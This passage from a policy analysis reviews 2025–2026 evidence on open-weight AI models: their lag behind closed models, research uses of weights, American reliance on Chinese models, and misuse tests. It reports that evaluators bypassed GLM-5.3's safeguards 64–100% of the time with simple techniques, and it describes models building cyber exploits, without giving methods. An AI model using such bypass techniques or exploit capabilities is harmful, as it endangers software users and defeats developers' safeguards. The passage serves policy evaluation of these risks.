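CSET's advice was close to NTIA's. Like Castro, CSET was wary of restrictions based on hypothetical capabilities. But it also suggested asking developers about their release plans, which addresses the problem of time because the answers could warn officials before a release.

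## How much of the missing evidence has been gathered?

In 2024, CSET and NTIA both asked for evidence that did not yet exist. The easiest part to supply was the size of the gap between open-weight and closed models, because evaluators can measure it for any released model.

### The gap between open-weight and closed models

The 2024 estimates varied so much partly because each respondent chose its own pair of models to compare. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, avoids this by combining many benchmarks into a single score. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the open-weight model with the highest score so far and found the last date on which the world's best model was not clearly better than that model. The lag averaged four months, up from three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

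"Not clearly better" is a lenient standard. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open-weight model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of them. The lag grows to six months if the open-weight model must have a strictly higher score. For example, Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026. That was above OpenAI's eight-month-old GPT-5 (150.0) but below Google's five-month-old Gemini 3 Pro (153.5).

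Even six months may be too low an estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Epoch notes that companies sometimes hold back their best closed models, and that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more to the public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on public ones.

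Governments now measure the gap too. In April 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. In July, CAISI (2026) assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), and named the American models with similar abilities. Their release dates imply a lag of about six months overall and four in cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same model. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a range of four to seven months because GLM-5.2 matched a February 2026 model on narrow tasks but only a November 2025 model on longer simulated attacks. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

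| Evaluator | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best available, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | About 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

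Policymakers therefore seem to have about half a year to act, less time than NTIA had for its consultation and report. But even with a short lag, open models can be much less capable than closed ones, because closed models can improve a lot in a few months. In April 2026, AISI saw two of its largest ever jumps in cyber ability, both from closed models. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models, even though the lag was only a few months.

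### What researchers do with the weights

CSET studied the first of its 2024 questions, about research that only open models make possible. In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) chose eight families of open-weight language models, including GPT-2, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral, mainly by downloads and appearances on a public leaderboard. They searched a database of more than 260 million scholarly articles for papers that named the models in the title or abstract, then reviewed up to 100 of the most cited papers for each family. They reviewed 557 papers (516 without duplicates) published between 2019 and 2024, and 258 of them (242 without duplicates) used a model in a way that required its weights.

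| Use | Share of the 258 papers | What the researchers do |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 67% | Train the model further for a particular task or subject |
| Examination | 27% | Study the model's internal workings |
| Compression | 27% | Shrink the model so that it runs on cheaper hardware |
| Modification | 16% | Change the model in other ways, for example to handle longer texts |
| Continued pretraining | 8% | Broaden the model's general knowledge with a large body of text |
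| Combination | 8% | Merge models, or join a language model to one that processes images |
| Hardware benchmarking | 1% | Test models on different chips and devices |

Many papers fall into several rows. One team in Singapore examined the layers of Llama 2 and Mistral models, identified some that matter for safety, and edited them to make the models more resistant to jailbreaks. In 2022, university researchers used GPT-2 to demonstrate a faster way of processing long texts, and at least seven other papers in the sample later used their method.

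Researchers did much less with closed models. Miller and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers, most of which mentioned GPT-4 or Claude 3. In all 129 papers that used those two models, researchers did so by prompting, which means sending inputs and studying the outputs. A separate search found eight papers in which researchers fine-tuned an OpenAI model through its API. OpenAI limited how much data researchers could upload for fine-tuning, and halved that limit during the CSET study.

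Universities contributed to 87% of the open-weight papers and companies to 50%. Miller and colleagues thought the universities' share was high mainly because academics publish more. Authors at US organizations contributed to 65% of the papers and authors in China to 38%, and 12% of the papers had authors in both countries.

This is good evidence that researchers use weights for work that developers of closed models don't allow, but weaker evidence of how much research depends on weights. Miller and colleagues excluded papers that only prompted an open-weight model, so the percentages describe only research that needed weights. They also counted uses of weights without estimating what researchers would have achieved without them. The sample leaves out unpublished work and any model released after April 2024.

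CSET had also asked how much limited resources and partial openness reduce the benefit. Most of the models in the study can run on one graphics chip or a small cluster, so a university lab can afford to experiment with them. Continued pretraining needs much more data and computing power, which may be why few papers attempted it. None of the eight model families has public training data, so the study could not show what full openness would add.

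### Chinese models and American users

American companies made the models in 163 of the 258 papers, so American releases probably helped some of the Chinese researchers in the sample, which is the kind of help that worried people in 2024. Chinese companies have since taken the lead in open-weight models. CAISI noted in November 2025 that a growing number of them were at the global open-weight frontier, and in July 2026 it judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out.

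Some commentators went further when Moonshot announced Kimi K3 that month. It beat Claude Opus 4.8, until recently Anthropic's flagship, in a text ranking by the evaluation site Arena, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. A week later the British and American governments published a joint test of Kimi K3's cyber abilities. CAISI reported that the model scored 32% on a benchmark of exploit development (creating working attacks on software flaws), better than GLM-5.2. The top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). In November, tests by the company Artificial Analysis still put Chinese open-weight models behind their American rivals, according to VnExpress' *Mô hình AI mở của Trung Quốc có thể kém hơn ước tính* (2026).

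Many American companies evidently find the Chinese models good enough. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the House Select Committee on China spent seven months investigating why, and obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. In their November report, the two chairmen concluded that companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customize and close to the best American ones, and that no American open-weight model competes on both price and performance. They also found that this use is hard to track, because a company can adapt and rename a model and build it into a product without disclosing its origin.

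The chairmen compared the models to network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace that equipment. They fear that American companies will depend on suppliers who can change their terms. Some new licenses already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Companies seem to depend on these suppliers mainly for future versions, since they can keep running the copies they already have.

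The chairmen also wrote that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models, a finding that bears more directly on CSET's question about rivals. Federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from leading American models and replicate their capabilities. CSET's 2024 article addressed rivals downloading American weights, but a rival can also train on a model's outputs without obtaining its weights, and restricting the release of weights would not stop this. It is hard to tell how much of the progress came from such copying and how much from the Chinese developers' own research.

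There is less public evidence on whether open weights give China a military advantage. The chairmen devoted one annex to Zhipu and the Chinese military's cyberspace force, and classified another annex.

### Tests of misuse

OpenAI tested for misuse before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as a malicious user might. The fine-tuned versions did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the "High" risk level in OpenAI's safety framework. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase biological capabilities. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that another open-weight model already scored at or near the same level on most of the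 biology tests.

This partly answers MIRI's objection that fine-tuning can bring out abilities that testers miss, because OpenAI used its own training methods, which few attackers could match. But OpenAI was judging its own product against its own threshold. The comparison with existing open-weight models also can't detect risk that builds up over a series of releases.

The results for GLM-5.3 were more worrying. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model able to build sophisticated cyber exploits from start to finish on its own. Anthropic gave access only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. In August, Z.ai announced a model with similar abilities. The company delayed publishing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new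 model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

The safeguards were weak despite the delay. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) bypassed them between 64% and 100% of the time, using simple techniques that failed against Claude models with safeguards. They published this for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and had an interest in showing that its own safeguards work better. But the exact rates matter less for an open-weight model, because anyone running it can circumvent the safeguards, as CAISI noted about GLM-5.2.

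Other evaluators agreed that GLM-5.3 is unusually capable. CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. In tests by the security firm Irregular, it completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that this was Irregular's best result for an openly available model. In a study by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for a web browser into working exploits before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

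GLM-5.3 probably carries some marginal risk even though better closed models exist, because developers can restrict or monitor the use of closed models, and earlier open-weight models were weaker. When Kapoor and colleagues judged this kind of risk to be low in early 2024, they assumed defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Defenders got Mythos Preview first, but their head start lasted only about five months.

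Evidence of actual harm is still limited. The House Committee on Homeland Security cites public reports that someone breached several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in the autumn of 2026 using an open-source tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The reports suggest that the attacker found an open-weight model useful, but they don't show that the attacker would have failed without one.

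Open weights also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a critic named Papadatos calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The objection seems right for organizations that are slow to install updates, and Epoch's browser study suggests that even those that install them promptly may be exposed for a time.

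The evidence on biological weapons is thinner. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards block fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models it used for comparison, but this doesn't show how much the model's answers would help someone make a weapon.

### What the government built

On January 20, 2025, less than six months after NTIA published its report, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, ending the requirement that some developers share their safety test results. In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which encouraged open-weight models and left developers to decide whether to release them. The plan also assigned CAISI to evaluate Chinese models.

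CAISI has done much of the evidence collection that NTIA proposed as a first step, and it tracks the gap between the leading American and Chinese models. It can work quickly. It finished assessing GLM-5.2 about three weeks after the release, and published the results of the joint test of Kimi K3 a few days before Moonshot planned to release the weights, which is close to the advance warning NTIA wanted. But there seems to be no link from the evidence to a decision, such as the thresholds NTIA proposed. In its summary of the GLM-5.2 findings, CAISI compares the model with American ones but doesn't name a level of ability at which the government would consider acting.

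The government has acted on closed models. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, according to Lawfare's October 2026 article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. Officials could not have withdrawn weights that people had already downloaded, so early access would be most valuable for open-weight releases. Those releases are reportedly exempt, as The Next Web also mentions.

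Reviewing American releases would not be enough, because Chinese companies do not have to wait for an American review. The House chairmen focused on the use of Chinese models instead, proposing that the government find out where they are running, share information about threats, and support American alternatives. They would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, as The Record reported in November 2026. These measures could reduce American dependence on Chinese developers, but they would not stop an attacker from getting the weights.
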